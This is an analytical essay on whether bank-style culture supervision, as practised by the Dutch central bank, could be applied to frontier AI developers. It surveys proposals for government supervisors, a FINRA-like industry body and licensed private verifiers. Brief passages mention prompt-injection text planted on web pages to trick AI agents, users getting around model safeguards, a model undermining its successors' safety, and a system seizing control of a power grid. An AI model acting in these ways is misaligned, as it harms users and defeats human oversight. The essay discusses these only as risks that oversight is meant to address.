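# What bank-style culture supervision would need in order to work on frontier AI developers

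## What bank culture supervision is and what it depends on

In culture supervision, a regulator directly examines how a firm's people make decisions, communicate, challenge one another and lead, on the view that these habits are a source of risk. Financial regulators took it up after the 2008 crisis. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), began in 2010, and an article on VoxEU describes it as the first supervisor anywhere to target culture and behaviour as risk factors. Regulators in Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong run their own programmes. The practice is also a possible model for supervising the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. Whether it could work there depends on whether the conditions it relies on at banks are also present at those companies.

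DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book for fellow supervisors, argues that governance structures were less to blame for the financial crisis than the way boards and managers behaved inside them. Its main example is the Libor scandal, in which employees of several banks rigged a benchmark interest rate. Rabobank, which paid €774 million over the scandal, called its offenders rotten apples. DNB instead wanted to know which aspects of leadership, strategy and incentives had made the rigging possible, and whether a supervisor could have spotted them earlier.

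### Supervision and rule enforcement

Prudential supervision is the continuing oversight of whether a financial firm operates safely. Supervisors routinely see private information, have discretion over what to do about it, and return the next year whatever they find. This differs from the enforcement of rules, which is how most people picture regulation. In enforcement, an agency hears of a possible breach of the law, investigates, and closes the case after fining or clearing the firm.

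Bank supervisors' basic tool is the examination, a structured inquiry that they can conduct without first suspecting the firm of breaking the law. It is backed by an access power, a legal right to obtain documents, data, premises, systems or interviews whether or not the firm agrees. Supervisors then rely largely on judgement to decide what to do with the material. Yadav, discussing a history of American bank supervision in *Futurizing Bank Supervision*, identifies "informed discretion" as what governs the work, and Wills builds his proposal in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* on the same pairing of information and discretion. An insider's speech published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) likewise describes deciding whether a bank is safe and sound as making a call about its future on imperfect information.

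The discretion does need a legal anchor. Dutch law requires banks to organise themselves so as to safeguard "controlled and sound business operations", and DNB reads behaviour and culture into that phrase. European guidelines help, because they expect the directors who oversee management to be ready and able to challenge it. A board with the right committees and a chairman nobody dares contradict may satisfy the organisation chart and still fall short. (The American counterpart is the ban on "unsafe or unsound practice", an open-ended standard that lets supervisors act against imprudent conduct even where it breaks no specific rule.)

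### How a culture examination runs

Supervisors usually examine a firm's culture because something already looks wrong. DNB gives the example of a midsize firm with a history of compliance trouble. It had been fined, and risk management had been given a clearer place in the organisation, but little had changed. The firm's regular supervisors asked for behavioural specialists because there was "something about the way these people behave" that they could not grasp.

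The specialists start by reading the firm's organisation charts, board minutes, incentive schemes and staff surveys. They form a hypothesis and choose one large decision to follow, such as an acquisition or a new product, because a concrete decision helps them find habits that nobody would think to describe in the abstract. They meet the board in person to explain what they are looking for. Directors fill in a self-assessment. Some have instead sent back a curriculum vitae or a letter saying that they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on a completed one. A survey collects the views of employees at all levels, for instance on whether managers live up to the firm's stated values.

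Interviews are the core of the method. The interviewer asks what a person's formal role in the decision was, then what the person actually did, and listens for odd turns of phrase. At one board, the word "respect" kept coming up. The specialists asked every member what it meant and concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticize plainly. They recorded this as a risk. Late in the process, two examiners sit in on a board meeting and watch who speaks, how often, whom the chairman passes over and whether anybody disagrees. They pay little attention to the agenda.

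Each interviewer sorts the findings alone, and then the team sorts them together. The team accepts a conclusion only when several of the instruments support it. Supervisors from outside the inspection, some of them from the separate Dutch markets regulator, then challenge the result, and do so again once the team has settled its final view. The resulting finding describes a behavioural pattern in a group. Typical examples are a dominant chief executive with docile colleagues, or so much informal deal-making that the formal board has nothing left to decide.

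DNB grades the finding red, orange or green and presents it to the board in a feedback session, which it calls a "challenging dialogue". It prefers debate in person to a long written report because it wants directors to take responsibility for the problem. A red finding brings formal pressure for quick change. An orange finding means there are serious risks that have mostly not yet caused financial losses. In those cases DNB explains what it expects and works on the board's blind spots. Then it monitors what the firm does. According to DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), a review of examinations at 19 banks since 2015, DNB has stayed closely engaged with some of the banks for several years.

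DNB's public explanation of the practice, *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, rules out a single prescribed culture. Other supervisors combine similar methods differently. The Australian prudential regulator uses interviews, focus groups, surveys and document reviews, and has tried text-analysis software. Supervisors also lack a shared definition of culture. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of remarks by current and former officials, one compares culture to a "woolly mammoth", and several would limit the work to "risk culture", the part that affects how people perceive and take risks. DNB's chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, says in the same collection that he is careful not to focus too much on culture and prefers to talk about behaviour and governance.

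There is little evidence that culture supervision changed banks. DNB reports better decision-making and more reflection on boards, as well as persistent problems, but it is assessing its own work. For *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (2019), Conley, Williams and colleagues interviewed 25 supervisors, bankers and advisers. They found the reception mostly favourable but concluded that the tangible effect "remains unproven", though they had not set out to measure it.

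### Four supports

Havenbank, an invented bank, has just bought a rival. The chief executive settled the deal with two allies before the board met. The chief risk officer wrote a memo about the rival's bad loans, but withdrew it when the chief executive called it unhelpful. The board approved the purchase in twenty minutes. Nobody broke a rule, and the bank's ratios look fine.

DNB-style examiners would notice that the minutes show no questions about so large a deal. In time they would hear about the memo. They would tell the board that objections at Havenbank are dropped before they reach it, and a year later they would look at how the bank made its next big decision. To do this, they need a continuing relationship with the bank, access powers, sanctions and specialist staff.

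A risk officer has no reason to confide in examiners who will visit once and never return, when her chief executive will still be there. DNB finds that people do not explain what is really going on until they trust the examiners, and that the trust they bring to an interview depends partly on earlier dealings with the supervisor. A firm can also put on an act more easily for a single visit. One bank chief executive told Conley and colleagues that his board works through its disagreements before any meeting that DNB will observe, for fear that the observers would misread them. Other bankers thought nobody could keep up an act for long, so it is unclear how common this is. Repeat visits clearly let the supervisor check whether firms have kept their promises. The same study describes two firms that would have looked alike without a return visit. At one, a director was furious at DNB's report,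 but the firm had made the proposed changes two years later. At the other, the follow-up found little change and lasting resentment.

Without access powers, Havenbank decides what the examiners see. It sends the governance policy and a favourable slide deck, and offers interviews with the two allies but not with the risk officer, who is on holiday that week. Compulsion also has a drawback. DNB says people are guarded because its supervision is mandatory, and its examiners raise this tension openly at their first meeting with the board. An access power lets examiners attend meetings and read the minutes, but candour depends mostly on their relationship with the people at the bank.

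Even with a relationship with the board and access to the bank, supervisors need sanctions, because without them the board can carry on as before. How much hard power the Dutch programme has is disputed. In interviews by Conley and colleagues, some bankers called it toothless, but more believed that its findings leak into DNB's "fit and proper" test, the official check on whether a person may serve as a director or senior executive. DNB's staff denied any direct link, and one said that a culture finding had never triggered a reassessment. A lawyer who advises boards thought the belief changed behaviour anyway, because "people do not change when there's no sanction". If he is right, a sanction can work without being used, but it has to exist, and directors have to think it could apply to them. A supervisor quoted by Starling Insights said that part of the job is to say no, and that a supervisor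 without a legal framework to back that up is stuck. Bank supervisors can also apply financial pressure through a capital add-on, which requires an individual bank to hold extra capital because of weaknesses found there.

Specialist staff are the easiest support to overlook. A team of accountants with full powers and a permanent desk at Havenbank would find a quorum, signed minutes and a lawful purchase, but would miss the significance of the memo that is not in the file. Before DNB launched its programme, it gave two employees seven months to read the research on leadership, decision-making and organisational psychology. It then hired four organisational psychologists, two experts in managing change and two lawyers with banking experience. By the time FINSIA, an Australasian finance association, profiled the unit, it had 13 experts and had completed about 100 assessments. Expertise in group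 behaviour is apparently not enough if bankers doubt that the examiners understand banking. Some of the bankers whom Conley and colleagues interviewed found the examiners too junior, and one member of the banking community said older directors were annoyed at having a 32-year-old in the room to judge their work.

The supports also depend on each other. A specialist without access can only interpret the slide deck, and a sanction is hard to defend if the people who found the problem cannot explain it. Even with all four in place, supervisors can miss things or act too late. *Not Only a Corporate Matter* (Winokur, 2026) recounts how the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 led to scrutiny of supervisors' own practices.

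### Frontier developers and how they differ from banks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually define these developers by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and some add a revenue threshold. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

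A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. A safety institute is a government body that tests models and studies their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access to a developer's systems, staff and documents is comparable to an employee's. Another possible overseer, taken from finance, is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. FINRA does this for American broker-dealers.

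If the Havenbank story happened at an AI developer, the deal would be the release of a new model, and the withdrawn memo would report a worrying test result. The examiners would still want to know why nobody on the board heard about it, but their circumstances would differ in four ways.

Supervisors of frontier AI developers would have very few firms to examine. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority is responsible for about 1,500 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Conley and colleagues. In its first five years of culture work, DNB carried out 20 examinations at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices. Numbers like these make a horizontal review possible, in which supervisors examine the same question at several firms at once and judge each against its peers. They also make it easier to hide which firms a finding concerns. Examination findings and ratings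 are confidential supervisory information, which the law forbids the bank and the supervisor to publish freely, and DNB removes the names from every case it describes in order to protect trust. When DNB writes that half of the banks it examined had a certain weakness, readers can't tell which banks it means. If a supervisor wrote the same about five developers, readers could probably soon work out which ones it meant. One advantage of having so few developers is that a unit the size of DNB's could get to know each of them well.

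A bank's large decisions, such as an acquisition or a new product, tend to reach the board as proposals with supporting papers. An AI developer's work is research, so a choice that matters for safety may be a researcher's decision about which test to run or when to stop looking into a strange result, and it may not appear in any minutes. DNB concentrates on boards and top management. Some interviewees thought this too narrow even for banks, and one said that middle managers are the people who really change a culture. The objection is stronger where people several levels below the board make the important decisions.

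The memo itself is also harder to judge at an AI developer than at a bank. Bank examiners may disagree about what culture is, but they broadly agree on what they are trying to prevent, because banks have failed many times and bad loans look much the same each time. At an AI developer, competent people can disagree about whether a test result is a serious warning or an artefact of the test. Wills, who favours supervision, acknowledges that many of the gravest risks from AI were still speculative when he wrote. An examiner can establish that an objection disappeared without knowing whether it was correct, but will find it harder to tell a board that it was reckless to go ahead when respected specialists would have done the same.

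Finally, no capital requirement applies to developers. A bank must fund part of its business with its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and a supervisor can raise the amount after a poor examination. The requirement also gives culture supervisors an outcome to measure. DNB justifies its programme by saying that risky behaviour appears before the financial damage does, so acting on it early prevents later solvency or liquidity problems. Supervisors can at least check that claim, because they already collect figures on banks' solvency. A developer's safety decisions can get worse while its finances stay healthy, so supervisors couldn't detect the decline from its balance sheet.

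## The case for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised

Writers who favour bank-style supervision of AI developers treat experts' disagreement about what is safe as one of their main arguments for it. They argue that nobody yet knows which rules would make frontier development safe, so governments need officials who watch the developers closely, learn as they go and can act on what they find.

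### Information, discretion and a licence

Peter Wills made the most systematic version of this case in 2025. He worries that regulation could block useful innovation or burden companies without reducing the risks. He expects rigid rules for frontier AI to go out of date quickly. A legislature that writes detailed rules has to know in advance what it wants to prevent, whereas supervisors can start with a broad task and adjust their demands as they learn.

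Supervisors in his account can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, observe meetings and evaluate a new product before it reaches the market. They then choose a response, which may be only informal advice. A company that volunteers information and addresses the supervisors' concerns can expect lighter oversight, so it has some reason to cooperate.

Wills thinks this arrangement suits industries in which private firms know more than the government. The supervisor learns over time. An official who has gone through ten of a developer's safety tests with the people who ran them will read the eleventh with a better idea of what is missing. Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, where the technology is complex and failures can do serious harm. These precedents show that governments turn to supervision under such conditions,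 but they are weaker evidence that it would work for AI, because regulators in those fields have a much longer record of failures to study.

Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), argues for using supervision only under three conditions, because supervisors hold real power, at times with little accountability. No other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks supervising companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta meets all three conditions.

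The claim that nothing else would work is the easiest to attack. Anyone who expects disclosure laws and lawsuits to keep developers careful will object that governments should try those first. Wills partly answers this objection by arguing that ordinary liability law may cope badly with society-wide harms, such as the use of a model to develop weapons. But how far the risks from AI outweigh the dangers of supervisors' discretion depends on how real those risks turn out to be.

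A statute would forbid developers to train a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. A company could decline supervision by staying below that threshold. Once it had accepted, it would risk losing its permission to train if it refused an awkward request from its supervisor.

Under this regime, a developer would no longer decide alone whether to release a risky model. Suppose it finds that its new model gives useful help with making a pathogen. The supervisors learn of the result from a regular report and ask for details. They might pass on a safeguard that worked at another company, since Wills expects spreading good practice to be their first job. If they judged the risk serious, they could delay the release or require changes to the model, and in an extreme case they could revoke the company's licence. They could also step in if the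 company meant to use the model only internally, because their access would cover unannounced capabilities. Wills also imagines them staggering releases to give safety-critical institutions time to adapt.

Wills concedes that supervisors may use their discretion arbitrarily, or so zealously that they block useful work, and that companies may struggle to know what compliance requires. Officials may also come to defer to an industry that knows more than they do and pays far better. Their remit may expand into matters that other regulators handle better, and their files would attract hackers. Wills believes that careful design and good hiring can contain these dangers and that none of them defeats the proposal. He offers specific remedies for some, such as limiting the mandate to the gravest risks. Arbitrariness is harder to prevent, because supervisors need discretion to deal with unforeseen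 problems, and a bad supervisor would abuse it.

American officials already exercise discretion over AI developers without a supervisory regime. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential intervention less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. The episode supports Wills's argument because it suggests that, without a supervisor, officials may still exercise discretion but improvise how they do it. It does not show that a supervisor would have made better decisions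 about those models.

### Why banks rather than drugs

Drawing on the study of banking, Peter Conti-Brown and Kevin Werbach, who teach legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, similarly call bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI companies in a Wall Street Journal op-ed (2026). They prefer it to an agency that approves products, as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and to product-safety statutes from Congress. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes their main reasons, which are that banks are too complex for legislation alone, too important to leave to the market and "too dynamic for one-time approval".

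*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares drugs with bank products. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does afterwards, whereas a failure in a bank's processes may turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Widely used AI systems are more like the bank's product. Users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and attackers plant text on web pages to trick AI agents that read it, so the developer has to keep watching for these problems after release. An official who approved the model on launch day would have judged only the dangers known at the time.

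Conti-Brown and Werbach also value confidentiality. Banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. Developers have similar secrets, such as an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard, and if the law relied only on public reports, they would have strong reason to leave such secrets out of them.

Under their design, the industry could fund the supervisor through fees. The supervisor's leaders would need Senate confirmation, and the president could remove them. Its expert staff would be protected from day-to-day political pressure. This is meant to combine political accountability at the top with independent judgement in each examination. But a president who wanted one developer left alone could replace the leaders who direct the examiners.

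*Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, an earlier paper by Conti-Brown and Vanatta, sets out a theory of bank supervision that helps to explain the proposal. In this theory, public officials and private bankers manage financial risk together, but the government cannot give up control of the risk that remains. An AI developer under such a system would go on managing its own risks, while the government kept a say where a mistake could harm everyone else. Werbach's newsletter, *The Road to Accountable AI*, lists a joint series on the "lessons (and anti-lessons)" of bank supervision for AI, which treats the banking record as a source of warnings as well as guidance.

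In an Arabic-language op-ed, *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes (2026) proposes a team of technically literate examiners at each frontier developer, present from the early design of a model. They would also run stress tests like those for the largest American banks, which must show every year that they could survive a severe recession under scenarios that the Federal Reserve sets. A developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had gained control of, say, a power grid, in a scenario that the company had not seen beforehand.

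A stress test would give supervisors a result to compare from year to year, which could partly make up for the missing capital figures. But a company might do well in the test and still handle awkward findings badly in its daily work. Hughes admits that bank supervisors have sometimes identified a danger but failed to deal with it. He wants AI examiners who understand the technology and have the courage to use their powers, and he would rotate the senior ones every three years so they don't grow too close to a company.

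### The company as the thing to regulate

A supervisor also needs to know whom to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies. The usual alternatives are laws that apply to particular models or to particular uses of AI.

Laws aimed at AI models typically cover only those trained with more than a set amount of compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, so training compute had become a worse guide to what a model could do.

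The computation used in training is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts halfway. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose whichever answer kept it unregulated. If lawmakers instead regulated developers only after they found a dangerous property in their models, such as a tendency to deceive, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

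Laws that regulate how AI is used can miss some of the gravest risks, which arise while a developer is training a model, before anybody uses it. Ordinary users would have little ability to detect these risks later. Such laws also spread the burden of compliance widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment for posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

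Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than model design, and generalist officials can follow it more easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections apply to Wills's prohibition, which uses a computing-power threshold, but he could replace that threshold with a spending test and keep the rest of his scheme. They also consider hybrids in which a single model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under regulation.

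The argument about risk matters more for supervision than the choice of trigger. A regulator that looked only at models would miss some dangers that arise from how a developer runs itself. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to prevent such things.

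Ball and Ramakrishnan are confident that a company could not evade the limit by splitting its research spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected businesses as one, and with so few frontier developers, the split would be obvious. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, they think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary but no longer enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

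They argue for regulating companies, but not specifically for supervising them as banks are supervised. They list possible duties, from publishing information to the constant government inspection that nuclear plants undergo, without endorsing any of them. They suggest that a developer could report new capabilities and dangers at regular intervals, as well as before major decisions. This would avoid arguments over what counts as a new model, and a supervisor with a continuing relationship with the developer could use the reports.

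### Why supervision should be continuous

Bennett, in an essay that builds on Wills, recommends that officials watch each company through "dedicated continuous supervision". Supervision is continuous if officials keep receiving information through routine reports, automated data from the company's own monitoring, regular conversations and unscheduled questions, and occasionally examine the company in more depth. It is dedicated if the same officials concentrate on one company for long enough to know it well. The Federal Reserve has had teams of this kind for the largest American banks.

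Bennett thinks finance and nuclear power are the only industries with the full version of this regime, and identifies five features they share. Three make the regime worthwhile: companies can learn to game predictable reports but find it harder to prepare for officials who may ask for anything, the organisations are too complex to understand from outside, and conditions can deteriorate quickly between scheduled inspections. The other two make it affordable: accidents cost enough to justify the expense, and there are few enough companies for each to have its own supervisory team. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier and thinks all five reasons apply to AI, with some doubt about whether it is especially prone to gaming.

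Speed is the most persuasive of the five reasons. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of new models, but Bennett expects the most serious future risks to arise earlier, when a company uses its most advanced model in its own research. That model might undermine the safety of its successors, or a thief might steal it, so an inspector who came only for the launch would arrive too late. Hughes makes the related point that hacking incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a small lapse of oversight at a developer could affect systems far outside it.

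Bennett cautions that governments may watch banks and reactors closely for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents, so the features the two industries share may not be good reasons for such close supervision. With only two cases, it is also hard to tell which features matter.

Bennett finds finance a more instructive parallel for AI than nuclear power, though nuclear power might seem closer because it also carries catastrophic risks. Nuclear inspectors have offices at the plant because the hazard is a physical process there. Bank examiners can do almost everything remotely, although the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to station staff at banks, while British regulators mostly do not. Bennett expects AI supervisors to need office space at the company mainly for close inspection of a model's inner workings, which they should do on site so that no copy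 of the model leaves the building. Finance also changes all the time, whereas nuclear plants have a more regular life cycle, with extra danger around new plants and designs. Financial firms also have a particular history of outwitting their regulators.

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that examiners had studied individual banks and neglected the risks that arose between them. Supervisors responded with stress tests and more horizontal reviews, which examine the same issue across several banks. Bennett thinks it is too early to say whether AI has an equivalent problem. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) already proposes an early-warning and response system for frontier AI along these lines.

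Both industries that Bennett uses as models have agreed measures of risk, such as the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but AI has no equivalent. Bennett argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision. That seems right when the alternative is fixed rules, because they would need such measures even more. But the lack of measures does not make an individual supervisor's judgement any easier to defend.

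### The step to culture

These are arguments for supervising developers in general. None of the writers argues that a regulator should examine an AI developer's culture. That conclusion can be inferred from their work only with further premises.

Some of these proposals come close to culture supervision. Wills would have supervisors interview staff and observe meetings, as DNB's examiners do, but to learn about capabilities and safety practices. Bennett lists a company's internal culture, along with its technology and key personnel, among the things a dedicated team would come to understand. Bennett also quotes a question that American bank supervisors ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", which would fit easily into a DNB interview. Hughes wants examiners to judge how well a company's leaders manage risk. Conti-Brown and Werbach focus on who should conduct the examinations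 and who should pay for them.

On governance, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law might require each developer to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Havenbank, the invented bank in the earlier example, had a chief risk officer, but she withdrew her memo.

The case for supervising culture depends on three assumptions, which are that developers make serious safety mistakes partly because of how their people treat dissent and bad news, that outsiders can detect those habits in a research organisation, and that telling the board about them changes what the company does. Wills's case for supervision doesn't depend on any of these. His supervisors could read a worrying test result and delay a release without asking why the researcher who found it had stopped pressing the point. A reader could accept his argument and still doubt that culture examinations are worthwhile,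 especially as there is so little evidence that they changed banks.

Wills's scheme alone would give a culture supervisor much of what DNB relies on, namely a continuing relationship with developers, access powers and sanctions. Wills asks for enough technical expertise to engage with developers, and Hughes for people who fully understand the technology, but neither asks for organisational psychologists like those DNB hired. Adding a few to a supervisor that already had its powers would probably cost little. By Wills's test, though, somebody would first have to show that less intrusive sources, such as staff surveys or whistleblower reports, could not reveal the same habits.

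## The case for a supervised industry body or licensed private verifiers

Wills, Hughes, and Conti-Brown and Werbach all want government officials to examine AI developers. Other writers agree that somebody should examine developers continually, but doubt that a government agency could hire people able to do it. They would have private organisations do much of the work under government oversight. Some want a single industry body that every frontier developer must join, while others prefer licensed firms that compete to check developers' work.

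### A FINRA for AI

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for an industry body. The plan is based on FINRA, which American broker-dealers must join and whose rules have the force of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can amend or delete its rules. Firms can appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing.

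Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages by funding it from industry fees, freeing it from slow rule-making procedures and letting it pay engineers about $1 million a year. He argues that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator but has done it repeatedly for self-regulatory organisations. This argument is based on what Congress has done in the past, so it would no longer hold if a serious accident persuaded legislators to make an exception.

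Thomas also wants to protect supervision from political pressure. Conti-Brown and Werbach would let the president remove their supervisor's leaders, and Thomas thinks any agency now has this weakness because the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. His industry body would have a non-profit board whose members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

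Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. The government supervisor, which Thomas would build around CAISI, would update the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Developers would jointly elect the industry members, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. Technical staff would draft the rules and the board would approve them.

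Thomas expects that, if left alone, the industry would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the industry's response was inadequate. The supervisor would also have to approve every rule before it took effect, partly because American constitutional doctrine does not let a private body make binding rules on its own.

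The body's examiners would audit developers' practices throughout a model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only inside a company would also have to pass safety tests. If a developer disputed a finding, it and the body would try to agree on a remedy, and formal hearings would be rare. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would concentrate on major violations that might call for large fines or suspending a model.

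### The danger of capture

The usual objection to self-regulation is capture, in which the regulated companies come to control their regulator. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Thomas replies that every form of regulation can be captured and that his design has several defences. Developers' representatives would be a minority on the board. If the body neglected its duties, the supervisor could punish it or act against a developer directly. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. He also thinks developers would want the body to scrutinise their rivals. Any rule burdens some companies more than others, so at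 least one would usually gain from strict enforcement.

The levy and the rivalry between developers protect less than Thomas suggests. Google develops frontier models and sells computing power, so it would be on both sides of the levy. Rivalry gives developers a reason to report one another's breaches, but much less reason to expose a weakness they all share, such as rushing safety tests before a release.

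Thomas's method of choosing independent board members creates a larger problem. A candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. Thomas wants the companies to respect whoever is appointed, but this rule would let their representatives block anyone likely to be hard on them. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint someone the industry members had rejected.

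The supervisor's power to write its own rules is a better defence. But to use it well, officials would need to know enough to recognise a weak rule and draft a stronger one. If government cannot hire enough experts to examine developers, which is a premise of the case for a private body, it may also struggle to supervise that body.

### What became of the plans

Thomas says that he proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026 and that Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper under the name "FARO". In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of the year.

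Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a similar plan within the government. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the proposed body would answer to the SEC and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the idea. Both Wall Street and the AI companies would have helped to set its safety standards. Thomas thinks the SEC has unmatched experience supervising such bodies but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

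Officials then circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The companies continued without the order, and in mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) described reported plans for an organisation modelled on FINRA.

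The three companies do not appear to have launched it by early December 2026. However, Jay Clayton, head of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton's task force began work on 4 October and has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), so they are due in early February 2027.

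For now, the companies have only a voluntary agreement with the White House, signed in September. They promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the agreement has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January.

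A standards authority founded by the companies would have the same weakness as this agreement, because a developer could leave or refuse to join. Thomas says a full version needs a statute. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body with protection from antitrust law, and federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to companies that met its approved standards. The purchasing rule would put some pressure on developers that sell to the government, but others could still stay out.

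### Licensed verifiers

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for regulating AI developers as companies, would let several private bodies compete to certify them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee these certifiers, and that developers choose whether to submit to one. The certifier would check that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (private lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to run a fraud, for instance, the victim could not recover the losses from the developer.

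Ball wants several competing certifiers because nobody yet knows which way of governing frontier AI works best, and each could try a different method. Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

The liability protection faces political opposition. Bessent told a House committee in September that developers should not be exempt from liability, arguing that holding them responsible for what they build is the best guarantee of safety (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Ball's protection is much narrower than a general exemption, but it is developers' main reason to volunteer. Without it, a legislature would probably have to make certification compulsory.

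State legislators have taken up parts of this model. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a similar exchange, in which private organisations designated by the state would certify AI models and certification would help developers defend themselves in injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers.

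The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would require outside checks on developers under federal law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

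The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, promotes this model. Fathom (2026) praised the bill for leaving verifiers free to improve their methods, but also wanted the government to have more ways of making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) objects that oversight under the bill would begin too late unless developers kept records as events happened and the verifiers were truly independent.

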